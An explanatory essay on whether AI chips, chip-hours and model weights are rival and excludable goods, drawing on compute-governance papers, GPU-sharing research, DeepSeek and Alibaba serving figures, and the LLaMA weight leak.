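# Rivalry and excludability of AI chips

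## What rivalry and excludability mean for an AI chip

Economists classify goods by their rivalry and excludability. A good is rival when one person's use leaves less of it for others, and excludable when someone can, at a reasonable cost, keep others from using it. An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models, most often a data-center GPU (graphics processing unit). It is both highly rival and highly excludable. A trained AI model is a computer file that is hardly rival and stays excludable only as long as its holder keeps it private.

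That difference explains much of governments' interest in chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, a policy that makes sense only if a physical object is easier to withhold than software. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that chips are "excludable" in a way that data, algorithms and trained models are not. How excludable a chip is depends on who can exclude users, when they can do so, and what they know about the user. Renting complicates this, because a renter uses a chip without ever physically having it.

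### Four kinds of goods

Paul Samuelson, an American economist, gave the idea of rivalry its modern form in 1954. He defined a "collective consumption good" as one that people enjoy in common, where no one's consumption subtracts from anyone else's. Bob and Sally can listen to the same symphony, but Sally cannot eat a grain of rice that Bob has already eaten. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, which gives these examples, Richard Musgrave proposed excludability as a separate criterion a few years later. A streetlight is not excludable, because if Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbor Sally from walking home by it.

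Samuelson's scheme included only private goods and public goods. In 1965 James Buchanan added club goods, which a group shares among its members while keeping everyone else out. In 1977 Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as groundwater, completed the table with common-pool resources, which people use up but cannot easily stop others from using.

| | Excludable | Hard to exclude |
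|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a car | Common-pool resource: fish in the sea |
| **Nonrival** | Club good: a film in a cinema | Public good: national defense |

The Ostroms also let each of the two properties range from low to high, instead of treating it as either present or absent. Many real goods fall somewhere in between. A swimming pool has room for one more swimmer until the lanes fill up, and a shared GPU server can similarly take more users until their jobs start to compete.

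All of these writers had consumers in mind. Paul Romer, a growth economist, applied the two properties to the things that firms use in production. His *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) describes rivalry as a purely technological attribute, while excludability depends on both the technology and the legal system. For example, a computer program doesn't run out when a second person uses it, and no law can change that, but a law can forbid copying the program and encryption can make copying pointless.

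Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design of a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers. It does not need to design the drive again. If X stands for the rival inputs (factory, workers) and A for the nonrival one (the design), then for any whole number λ

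F(A, λX) = λF(A, X).

Suppose the firm had spent 20,000 hours designing a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make. Two factories would then produce three times the original storage from twice the inputs. Whenever the nonrival input is also productive, F(λA, λX) is greater than λF(A, X).

AI fits this framework quite well, with chips in X and model weights in A. The weights are the file of numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. A company that doubles its chips can serve roughly twice as many users with the same weights, and it pays for the training once.

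The hardware also has a nonrival part, the design of the chip. *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?* (Romer, 1990) uses the example of a lawsuit reported in the newspapers, in which Intel sued a former employee over his alleged use of company secrets. Intel claimed to have invested hundreds of millions of dollars in its microprocessor designs, but the alleged theft did not stop the company from using them. Finished microprocessors are rival, because someone who steals a crate of them leaves the owner without them.

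### Chip, chip-hour and output

People in AI use "compute", short for computing power, to mean at least three things. Mixing up these meanings leads to mistaken claims about whether compute is rival or excludable.

The first is the chip, a durable object that is in one place and has one holder at a time. It is a clear example of a private good, like the car in the table.

A chip-hour is the use of one chip for one hour, and this is what a user needs. A chip can do only a limited number of operations in an hour, so one user's work displaces work that another could have run. Chip-hours are also a flow, so they cannot be stored. If a chip sits idle for an hour, that hour's capacity is lost.

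The output of a computation is information, such as a paragraph of text, a weather forecast, or the weights of a new model. Any number of people can use it at once, and anyone who has it can copy it at almost no cost.

A training job that needs 1,000 chips for 30 days uses 1,000 × 30 × 24 = 720,000 chip-hours. A second job of the same size needs another 720,000. An owner with only 1,000 chips must either make the second customer wait a month or find 1,000 more chips. If the chips stand idle for a day between the two jobs, the owner loses 24,000 chip-hours and cannot make them up later by running the chips harder. Sastry and colleagues mention a supercomputer of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Amazon's cloud division had recently announced. It supplies 480,000 chip-hours a day, so it could finish one of these jobs in a day and a half if the work divided perfectly, which it rarely does in practice.

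Now suppose the second customer wanted the same model that the first job produced. A copy of the weights would be enough, with no extra training cost, just as Romer's disk-drive design can be reused without being developed again. Running the copy would still take chip-hours, but Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, far fewer than training does. Withholding chips from someone who already has the weights therefore limits how many copies that person can run, and how fast, but does little to stop them from running the first few.

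Excludability also differs between the three. An owner can exclude people from a chip by locking it in a building. Whoever controls the connection to the chip can exclude people from its chip-hours, and can cut off a customer at any point during a session. An owner can also sell chip-hours and keep the chip, which is how Chinese firms can use Nvidia chips in other countries without importing any.

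The excludability of a chip's outputs, such as model weights, depends largely on how the developer releases them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes weights as nonrival once they are released. The developer can keep the file on its own machines and let customers send queries to the model, give the file to approved users, or publish it for anyone. In the first case, outsiders get answers but not the weights, so exclusion works about as well as it does for chips. Once the weights are published, as DeepSeek-R1's were, nobody can recall the copies.

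### The argument from possession

Sastry and colleagues argue that AI chips are excludable because someone always has physical possession of them. Anyone who wants to run a computation on a chip must either possess it or, more commonly, rent time on it from a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power from machines it owns or operates). Instructions reach the chip over physical network equipment, and the possessor decides how to configure that equipment. If all else fails, the possessor can pull out the network cable or the power cord. The possessor can therefore grant computing power to particular actors or uses and withhold it from others.

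Unlike chips, data and algorithms can be kept private only until they are published. After that, anyone who has downloaded a copy can pass it on, even if the original website deletes the file. The paper calls this the "copy problem", a term from earlier work. Societies try to manage it with intellectual property rights, contracts and criminal law, which work imperfectly at home and worse across borders. The paper gives the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. It also raises the concern that rules against copying will mostly restrain law-abiding people, while foreign or criminal actors continue to copy.

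They rate compute "high" on excludability, data "medium" and algorithms "low". Trained models also get "medium", which is higher than one might expect for something that can be copied at almost no cost. Many developers never release their weights, which helps explain the rating. But it averages over two very different situations, since weights are highly excludable on a well-guarded server and hardly excludable at all on a public download site.

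The paper acknowledges that hackers can in theory break into someone's computing cluster and use it, but argues that the possessor can easily expel them after detecting them, and that monitoring energy and compute use could reveal the intrusion. This seems right as far as it goes, but much depends on how soon the possessor detects them. Expelling intruders stops further loss of chip-hours but doesn't recover the hours they have already used, and if they have copied a file, unplugging the chip doesn't remove the copy.

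The paper's argument shows that whoever possesses a chip can exclude others from it, but not that a government or manufacturer can. This is a larger difficulty, and the paper's wording makes it easy to miss. Before a sale the distinction matters little, because the seller holds the chip and the government can forbid the seller to ship it. After delivery the buyer holds the chip, and the same physical facts let the buyer exclude the seller and, if the chip is abroad, the seller's government. The property that makes chips attractive to regulators before shipment therefore makes them harder to regulate afterwards.

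Later writers tend to simplify the claim. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls compute excludable because export controls and licensing can restrict access to advanced chips. This replaces a physical fact with a weaker, legal one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts the contrast between physical hardware and "infinitely replicable" software, but argues that controls on physical goods people want inevitably lead to illicit transport. Both points can be true, because smuggling a server is much harder than copying a file, but people will still do it if the server is valuable enough.

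Excluding someone from chips is usually a means of excluding them from some capability, but it becomes less effective over time. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the 2024 paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out that better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the computing power a given capability requires, so the capability becomes less excludable even if every chip stays where it is. They argue that the most capable models will still need the largest clusters as long as adding compute keeps improving performance. This supports using chips to control access to the most advanced capabilities, but not to older ones. The argument also fails for specialized systems such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took about a hundredth of the computing power of a model like GPT-4. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*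 (2025) adds that the types of compute suitable for AI development could change.

Heim and colleagues disclose that several of the paper's nineteen co-authors worked at OpenAI, and they say it is healthy to suspect bias toward AI developers. Readers can check the part of the argument that rests on possession against how a data center works, so it requires little trust in anyone. The broader conclusion, that governments should act through chips, could more easily be affected by the co-authors' interests.

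### Who can exclude, and by what means

Excludability depends partly on circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by the economist Harold Demsetz that cars are private goods because locks are cheap and the government enforces property rights in cars. If locks were expensive, or the government stopped prosecuting car thieves, cars would become less excludable. Goods can also become more excludable. It was hard to stop people from tuning in to analog radio broadcasts, but digital technology made it easier.

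Romer gives the example of a parking space at a shopping center, which is clearly rival but costs more to guard than it is worth. Guarding an AI chip in a data center costs very little relative to the chip's value, because the chip is valuable and shares a building with many others, all protected by one set of doors and one network.

There are three ways to exclude someone from using an AI chip: physical possession, law and technical locks. Whoever physically holds the chip can cut its power, which stops all use immediately, without needing to know who the user is. This only works for chips inside the holder's building.

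Law extends exclusion further, because a government can refuse an export license, order a cloud provider to drop a customer, or seize a shipment. But these measures depend on people who know whom they are dealing with and are willing, or afraid enough, to comply. A seller who believes a false name on an order form will unknowingly ship chips to a barred buyer.

Technical locks include the passwords and network rules that an operator uses to admit some users and turn away others. They could also include mechanisms inside the chip. Heim and colleagues describe a chip that could form fast connections with only a small number of other chips, so that a buyer could not assemble a cluster for training the largest models. They noted in 2024 that no such chip existed. Such a lock would keep working after the sale, when the maker no longer has the chip. But the maker would have to build it in beforehand,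 and the buyer would have physical access to the hardware and plenty of time to attack it.

Because the industry is concentrated, companies near the start of the supply chain can more easily exclude buyers. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-center GPU design, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, made the lithography machines that TSMC depended on. A buyer refused by one of these suppliers has few alternatives.

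An AI chip's designer, owner and operator may be different parties, and each of them, like the governments involved, can exclude users at a different point. Suppose an American company designs a chip, an investment fund buys it, a data-center firm in Malaysia runs it, and a software company in a third country rents it by the hour. The designer could have refused the sale but can do little now unless it built in a lock. The fund can decline to renew its contract with the data-center firm, but only the data-center firm can cut off the software company immediately. The American government's best chance to block access was when it decided whether to grant the export license, while the Malaysian government can still send inspectors to the data center.

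An operator can exclude a named customer much more easily than a particular use. It can usually find out who is paying, though a customer can get around this by giving a false name. It sees much less of what the customer does. According to Heim and colleagues, it can see the number and type of chips, the times of use and the volume of internet traffic. From these it can sometimes guess whether a customer is training a model or running one, since a cluster that serves the public needs constant traffic while a training run typically reads data stored on site. Telling a harmless training run from a dangerous one is harder.

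## How one GPU server is shared among many users

A single GPU can serve dozens of users at once, and a server, which usually holds eight GPUs, can serve hundreds. The chip is still rival, but most jobs leave part of it idle, and other jobs can use that part until the chip has no spare capacity.

A GPU's capacity has several components. Processing units do the arithmetic, and an Nvidia H100 has up to 132 of them. Memory holds the model and the data the chip is working on. Bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between memory and the processing units. A job can use up one of these while using very little of the others.

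Much of a GPU's capacity is often idle. *Mosaic* (Strati, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an advertising service at Meta whose GPUs were 20 to 40 percent busy throughout a week, and a Microsoft study of 400 jobs that found utilization of 50 percent or less.

### Taking turns

By default, programs on an Nvidia GPU take turns, which engineers call time-slicing. If programs A and B share a chip, A gets the whole chip for a fixed slice of time. The GPU then sets A's work aside, runs B for its own slice, and returns to A. Both users see steady progress, but as *Pinpoint resource allocation for GPU batch applications* (2025) explains, only one program can work at any given moment.

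Time-slicing lets another program use the chip when one has nothing to run, but it doesn't let other programs use the parts of the chip that a running program doesn't need. A program that needs a tenth of the processing units leaves the other nine tenths idle for its entire turn. The chip also computes nothing while it switches between programs.

*Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (Schieffer, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of sharing an H100. Under time-slicing, a program that simulates how molecules bind to each other kept about 20 percent of the chip's processing capacity occupied. Occupancy rose to 38 or 39 percent when copies of the program ran side by side on separate parts of the chip. Time-slicing also used about 600 megabytes of memory per program before any work began.

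### Splitting the chip

Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one chip into as many as seven parts. An administrator chooses the sizes from a fixed list, and the hardware gives each part its own processing units, memory and path between the two. Each part appears to a user's program as a small GPU. Cloud providers can rent these parts out separately. Google Cloud's *Running multi-instance GPUs* lists the feature for Nvidia's data-center chips from the A100 to the GB200.

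Dividing a chip this way wastes some of its capacity. On the 96 GB H100 that Schieffer and colleagues tested, each of the seven smallest parts had 16 processing units. Together they had 112 of the chip's 132 units, so 15 percent of the units sat idle no matter how busy the users were. In addition, 17.5 GiB of memory was not assigned to any part. The limit of seven parts matched the layout of the older A100, which has seven clusters of processing units. The H100 has eight clusters but kept the limit, and Nvidia gives the same maximum for its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

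Splitting a GPU among several programs usually gets more work out of it. Schieffer and colleagues compared running seven copies of a program at once with running them one after another on the full chip. Averaged over their programs and methods of sharing, throughput rose to about 1.4 times its original level. On the seven-way split, it rose to 2.5 times for a search program and 2.4 times for a fluid simulation, both of which had left most of the full chip idle. Two programs that already kept the chip busy lost up to 5 percent, so sharing seems only to recover capacity that a single user was wasting.

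A fixed partition also creates exclusion inside the chip, because one user can't borrow spare memory from another user's part. A language model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, needs 16 GB and won't fit in the smallest part of that H100, which has 11 GiB. Schieffer and colleagues made it fit by storing the parameters at 8 bits, which lowers the quality of its answers. For programs slightly too big for their part, they also propose keeping some of the data in the main processor's memory, which the GPU in their machine can reach over a fast link. *Flex-MIG* (2025) proposes a way to combine several parts for one job, but it covers only small and medium models and leaves out large language models and long training runs.

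Nvidia also offers a looser way to share a chip, the Multi-Process Service, which divides the processing units in software but leaves memory capacity and bandwidth undivided. This is more flexible, and two of the programs that Schieffer and colleagues tested made better use of bandwidth with it. But a fatal error in one program stops every other program running on the chip at the time, so the researchers consider the service unsuitable for separate users.

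### How much neighbors slow each other down

Nvidia says that with MIG "one client cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients". This is roughly true of processing units and memory, but too strong for the chip as a whole. Schieffer and colleagues found that a small training job running alone drew 500 to 650 watts. Seven such jobs, each on its own part of the chip, together exceeded the chip's 700-watt limit, so the chip periodically lowered its clock speed, which slowed all of them. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) adds that the parts still share the connection to the rest of the server and a table the chip uses to look up memory addresses.

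Interference is much worse without hardware partitions. Strati and colleagues ran an urgent job, which had to answer requests quickly, alongside a background job on the same H100. They measured the time within which the urgent job answered 99 percent of its requests. When both jobs ran freely, this time grew more than tenfold for several workloads. When each job had its own processing units, it was still 1.1 to 7 times as long as when the urgent job ran alone, because the jobs still competed for memory bandwidth and cache (a small, fast store of recently used data).

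One remedy is a scheduler that predicts how much each piece of background work would slow an urgent job and holds it back if the delay would exceed a set limit. Each prediction takes a few millionths of a second. In most tests, at most 1 percent of requests exceeded the limit, and in the worst case 1.2 percent did. This is also a form of exclusion, because the operator's software turns work away moment by moment based on how the two programs use the hardware, regardless of who owns them.

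That protection slows the background job. When Strati and colleagues let the urgent job slow down by only 10 percent, a Llama language model in the background averaged about 2 percent of the speed it would have had on its own chip. At that rate, a second GPU is cheaper than sharing. When they let the urgent job take 60 percent longer, the Llama model reached about 56 percent of its full speed, and sharing roughly broke even. Whether two jobs can profitably share a chip therefore depends a lot on whether either user is willing to wait.

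Sharing can also slow one operation much more than the other. In *PairSight*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of operations on an A100 and found that the same operation could slow down very little or take more than twice as long, depending on what ran beside it. Operations that mostly do arithmetic slowed little beside any neighbor, while many that move a lot of data slowed markedly beside both kinds. The researchers attribute most of this to the cache and memory path that the operations share.

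Users can also compete for parts of a server outside the GPU, such as its main processor. In one case in *Measurement-Driven Diagnosis and Mitigation of Host-CPU Co-location Interference in Single-GPU LLM Serving* (2026), a language model had a GPU to itself but shared the machine's main processor with an ordinary web server. The model's throughput fell by 78.8 percent, and users waited more than five times as long for the first piece of an answer. The main processor was late in sending work to the GPU, and this seems to have caused more of the slowdown than the GPU's own calculations did.

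### Batching many users' requests

Most people who use a chatbot share chips through batching, which means the chips work on many users' answers at once. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the chip must read the model's weights from memory, which takes much longer than doing the arithmetic for a single user. With batching, the chip reads the weights once, applies them to every user's latest token, and produces one new token for each user.

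Within a batch, the weights are therefore nonrival in practice as well as in theory, because each read of the weights from memory serves every user. But each user also needs some memory of their own. For every token of a conversation, each layer of the model stores numbers called keys and values, which are used to generate later tokens. This store is called the key-value cache, and it grows with the length of the conversation.

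Take an 80 GB chip and a model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, each. The weights occupy 16 GB and leave about 64 GB. Suppose the model has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) of size 128, and stores these numbers at 16 bits too. The cache for one token then takes

32 layers × 2 (key and value) × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes.

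*Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the same amount, 128 kilobytes per token, for a real model of this shape. A user with a context of 8,192 tokens, counting both the conversation so far and the answer, needs 131,072 × 8,192 bytes, or about 1.07 GB, so 64 GB has room for 59 such users.

A 60th user must wait, accept a shorter context or go to another chip. The operator could also take some memory from the other users. If every user accepted a context of 4,096 tokens, 119 would fit. The chip needs some memory for intermediate results, and if the operator set aside 10 percent of the 80 GB, about what Xiang and colleagues leave free, the number of users with full-length contexts would drop from 59 to 52.

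The number of users who fit on a server depends as much on the model's design as on the chip. With 32 key-value heads instead of 8, each user would need four times the memory and only 14 would fit. The 8-head design is nonrival in Romer's sense, and anyone can copy it. It makes room for 45 more users on the same hardware, though each place can still hold only one user at a time.

Users slow each other down long before memory runs out. An A100 with 80 GB of memory can read about 2 terabytes a second. With one user, it must read 17 GB for each token (the weights plus one cache), which takes about 8.5 milliseconds and allows at most 117 tokens a second. With 59 users, it reads the weights once and 59 caches, about 79 GB, which takes about 40 milliseconds. Each user's speed falls to about a fifth, or 25 tokens a second, while the chip's total output rises nearly thirteenfold, to almost 1,500.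 The arithmetic for all 59 users would take only about 3 milliseconds at the chip's rated speed, so they are competing for bandwidth and memory rather than processing power.

Operators have to choose a point on this curve. *InferenceX Articles*, from the AI hardware testing firm SemiAnalysis, describes the choice as a balance between total throughput and "interactivity", the number of tokens per second that one user receives. A chatbot can slow down considerably before users mind, because people read slowly. Slower output sooner becomes a problem for a program that waits for each answer before taking its next step.

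### DeepSeek's servers

In 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures on its V3 and R1 service for the 24 hours from noon on February 27, Beijing time. According to DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), which reproduces the figures, the company used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 GPUs. The service processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens.

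Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* gives averages of 73,700 input tokens and 14,800 output tokens per second per server. These can't both be averages over all the servers, because 168 billion output tokens a day is only about 8,600 per second per server. DeepSeek probably runs two separate services, one to read prompts and one to write answers, with each figure averaged over only the servers doing that job.

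Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives an average output speed of 20 to 22 tokens a second, presumably for each answer. If so, a server that generates 14,800 tokens a second is working on about 700 answers at once, or almost 90 per chip.

This makes each user cheap to serve. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which comes to $87,072 for the day. If the entire cost is assigned to output tokens, a million of them cost about 52 cents, and an hour of uninterrupted output for one user costs about 4 cents. Renting the whole eight-GPU server for that hour would cost $16.

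DeepSeek needs large batches partly because its V3 model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, and chooses different groups of them, called experts, for different tokens. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out that this weakens the advantage of batching. Two users' tokens often need different experts, so the chip has to read more weights for the second user instead of reusing the first user's. An operator needs many more users at once to get the same benefit, and all their caches need memory, so the operator has to spread the model across several servers.

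Of DeepSeek's 608 billion input tokens, 56.3 percent matched text whose key-value cache the company had already stored on disk. Such text might be the earlier part of a conversation or a standard set of instructions. The stored cache is information, so the service could reuse it without repeating the calculation. Excluding these tokens would considerably lower the figure for input tokens per server.

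DeepSeek's figures are its own measurements from a single day, but an outside team came close to them using the published weights. SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens a second for each server of eight H100s, in a test with 2,000-token prompts. The comparison is loose because the chips were different and test prompts of equal length are easier to handle than live traffic. Still, the result makes DeepSeek's numbers believable.

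At night, when fewer people used the service, DeepSeek moved some of its servers to research and training. Chip-hours cannot be stored, so the idle hours on those servers would otherwise have been wasted. At the daytime peak, 278 servers were answering users, and the company's researchers could not use them.

### Alibaba's Aegaeon

Batching works only for users of the same model, because the chip has to apply the same weights to all of them. This is a problem for a company that offers many models. Xiang and colleagues found that 94.1 percent of 779 models on Alibaba Cloud's model marketplace received only 1.35 percent of the requests but occupied 17.7 percent of about 30,000 GPUs.

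An operator could keep several models in one chip's memory, but at 16 bits only two models of 14 billion parameters fit on 80 GB. It could also load a model when a request arrives and remove it when the answer is complete. The trouble is that answers take a long time. If requests for each of M models arrive at random at an average rate λ, and an answer takes an average time T, the expected number of models in use at any moment is

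M × (1 − e^(−λT)).

If 100 models each receive 0.037 requests a second and take about 17 seconds to answer, more than 46 of them are in use at a typical moment, even though they receive fewer than four requests a second in total. Loading models on request therefore lets each GPU serve only two or three models.

Aegaeon, a system that Xiang and colleagues built, can switch models in the middle of an answer. It pauses one model between two tokens, copies its users' caches to the server's main memory, loads another model's weights and continues a different user's answer. This works because the chip generates tokens faster than the service has promised to deliver them. In one example, the chip needs 0.025 seconds per token, and users expect one every 0.1 seconds. Three models share the chip, and each runs for 3 seconds at a time, producing 120 tokens per user. Switching takes another 3 seconds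 in total, so a full round lasts 12 seconds, the time in which each user is due 120 tokens. The system holds back finished tokens and releases them evenly, so users don't notice the gaps.

Switching between models quickly was difficult because starting up the software for a model with 13 billion parameters could take 26.9 seconds. Xiang and colleagues cut the switch to less than a second, mainly by keeping the software running and replacing only the weights and caches. In tests on 16 H800 GPUs, ten of which generated answers, Aegaeon handled up to 70 rarely used models, or seven for each of those ten GPUs. It could sustain 2 to 2.5 times as many requests as an earlier system that switched models only between answers. But when the researchers required a first token within 2 seconds and another every 0.02 seconds, Aegaeon no longer beat a system that kept two models in memory, so its advantage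 depends on users accepting slightly slower responses.

Alibaba then used Aegaeon for 47 of its models, 28 small ones that run on one GPU each and 19 larger ones that need four each. Xiang and colleagues report that this cut the number of Nvidia H20 GPUs serving these models from 1,192 to 213, a reduction of 82 percent. They saw no failures to meet the promised speeds over 70 hours. Alibaba Cloud (2025) also says it has deployed the core technology, but most of the team work for Alibaba, so there is little independent evidence for the saving.

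The 82 percent saving applies to 47 mostly little-used models and is a poor guide to the saving for popular ones, whose users can already fill large batches. Putting many models on each chip probably contributed less to the saving than the test results suggest. Giving each of the 47 models a single copy would take 28 + 19 × 4 = 104 GPUs, fewer than Aegaeon uses, so the old arrangement must have included many spare copies. Xiang and colleagues say that Alibaba keeps extra capacity for peaks and breakdowns. Models seldom all peak at once, so a shared reserve can be much smaller than 47 separate ones.

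Aegaeon also raised average utilization of the chips to 48.1 percent. Before, it had ranged from 13.3 percent on the copy with the least work to 33.9 percent on the copy with the most. Utilization could roughly double again at most, and only if the operator gave up its reserve capacity.

### Why large training runs share badly

These methods are of little use for a large training run, which can occupy thousands of chips, each handling part of the data or the model. The chips exchange results after each step, and none can start the next step until it has the results it needs. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, studied five months of training at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and noted that a few slow machines can stall the whole job.

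Sharing makes slow chips more likely. Suppose a run uses 1,000 chips that must all finish before the next step, and a neighbor's job makes one of them take 30 percent longer. The whole step then takes 30 percent longer, so the run loses as much chip time as 300 chips would use in a normal step, even though the neighbor used only a small part of one chip. Even rare delays can affect most steps. If each chip independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a delay in any given step, about 63 percent of steps will have at least one.

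Training runs leave some capacity idle, for example while chips wait for each other's results. But the gaps are short and scattered across the cluster, and an outside job that runs past the end of one delays the whole training run. Developers are usually better off reserving the whole group of chips and leaving the gaps unused. Others can still use the cluster before or after the run, as DeepSeek's day and night shifts show, but sharing it during the run is difficult.

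So the number of people using a chip is a poor guide to whether it is rival. Users compete for its operations, memory, bandwidth or time, and sharing makes room for more of them only while some of that capacity is idle. A company that cannot buy more chips can gain a great deal by finding idle capacity, as Alibaba did, but once that capacity is in use, a new user can get in only if someone else waits or accepts slower service. Whoever runs the scheduling software decides who that will be.

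## Model weights that were copied: LLaMA and DeepSeek-R1

Any number of people can use copies of a model's weights at once, whereas a GPU server has limited capacity. But the first holder of the weights can lose the ability to stop others from using them, as Meta did with LLaMA in about a week in 2023.

### The LLaMA leak

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered researchers LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the models beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a comparison. Researchers at institutions, government agencies and nongovernmental organizations could request the weights if they agreed to a noncommercial license. Meta decided on requests case by case, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop.

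Meta gave everyone it approved a complete, working file and relied on each of them to keep a promise not to share it. The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of recipients. Suppose a developer sends its weights to 500 people, and each independently has a 1 in 200 chance of passing them on. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92 percent. With ten recipients, it is about 5 percent.

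A week after Meta's offer, someone posted a link to the weights on the anonymous message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to each other, so there is no central server to shut down. At 16 bits per parameter, the four models come to about 236 GB, which a 100-megabit-per-second home connection can download in a little over five hours.

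Users soon put copies of LLaMA's weights on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models, and Meta filed takedown requests. In a notice about one copy, quoted by Vice, Meta complained of unauthorized distribution and copyright infringement. That copy went offline, and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users against uploading the weights. By then several torrents offered the model, and someone had asked Meta to add a torrent link to its GitHub page. Meta did not deny the leak. In a reply quoted by the reporter Sam Boughedda, it said only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process".

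The requests worked where Meta could find a company to send them to. They made the leaked weights less convenient to get and probably discouraged businesses from building products on the model without a license. They couldn't remove copies from private computers, which were enough to keep the torrents going.

### The release of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek deliberately published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, on January 20, 2025. Anyone could download the weights without applying, and the MIT license let them use, change and sell the model. About a week later, Delangue counted more than 500 models that Hugging Face users had made from R1, with 2.5 million downloads in total. Download counts are a poor measure of users, because one person can download a file many times or share it outside the site, but there were clearly far too many copies for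 anyone to trace.

DeepSeek also published six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It made them by training existing open models on R1's answers, and two of the six started from later versions of Meta's Llama.

Developers still release strong models this way. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. By Moonshot's own assessment, reported in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beats some leading closed models on certain tasks, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch. If that is roughly right, the models that anyone can copy are not far behind closed models.

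### What a copy costs

R1 has 671 billion parameters. At 8 bits, or one byte, each, the weights take up about 671 GB and fit on an ordinary one-terabyte drive. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second, copying them takes

671 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 gigabits per second ≈ 537 seconds,

or about nine minutes. A home connection of 100 megabits a second would need about 15 hours. The transfer uses some of the sender's bandwidth, which is rival, but only while it lasts. Afterwards the sender still has the file and every chip that trained it.

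Someone who receives a copy of a model's weights saves the chip time used to train it. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, the model from which it developed R1. That is almost four times the 720,000 chip-hours that 1,000 chips supply in 30 days.

### What it takes to run one

Anyone who copies a model's weights still needs chips to run them. DeepSeek-R1's weights take up 671 GB, but a common server with eight 80 GB chips holds only 640 GB. The operator also needs memory for each user's key-value cache. Nine chips could hold the weights, but servers usually come with eight, so the operator would normally use two servers. Their 16 chips hold 1,280 GB, which leaves about 609 GB for caches and other working memory.

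Running a second copy at the same time takes another 16 chips. A person could make 100 copies of the file over the 10-gigabit link in about 15 hours, but running all 100 at once on such servers would take 1,600 chips.

The model can also run on less hardware. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB of memory, so a single server with eight of them can hold the model with memory left over. An operator can also store the parameters at 4 bits each, which reduces the weights to about 336 GB, small enough for five 80 GB chips, though the answers may get worse.

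Someone who doesn't mind waiting can run R1 without AI chips. Like V3, R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so at 8 bits per parameter the computer must read about 37 GB per token. An ordinary server with enough main memory, reading 400 GB a second, could produce at most about 11 tokens a second for one user, which is slow but usable. The smallest of the six models that DeepSeek released with R1 needs about 3 GB at 16 bits per parameter and runs on a laptop, though it is far less capable than R1.

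For people who already have the weights, the effect of a chip shortage depends on what they want to do. A company that wants to serve millions of customers needs thousands of chips. But Sastry and colleagues point out that some dangers don't grow with the number of copies running. If a model designed a new pathogen, people could share the design widely even if the model had run only once. The researchers also say that finding out which computers are running a given model is extremely difficult, because each copy needs so little computing power.

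### Secrecy and the nuclear comparison

Before releasing a model, a developer can use secrecy to exclude others from its methods as well as its weights. Sastry and colleagues expected leading companies to become less open about their algorithms, and contrasted OpenAI's publications on GPT-2 with those on GPT-4.

Secrecy usually can't be restored after a single failure. When the police recover a stolen chip, the thief no longer has it and the owner can use it again. But the owner of a stolen hard drive with model weights on it can't be sure, even after the police recover it, that the thief made no other copies.

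Governments have tried to control secret technical knowledge before, most famously about nuclear weapons. In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare training an AI model with enriching uranium. Both need a physical input that is hard to produce and that governments can track, and both can lead to safe or dangerous products. They liken a chip processing data to a centrifuge enriching uranium, and a data center to an enrichment plant.

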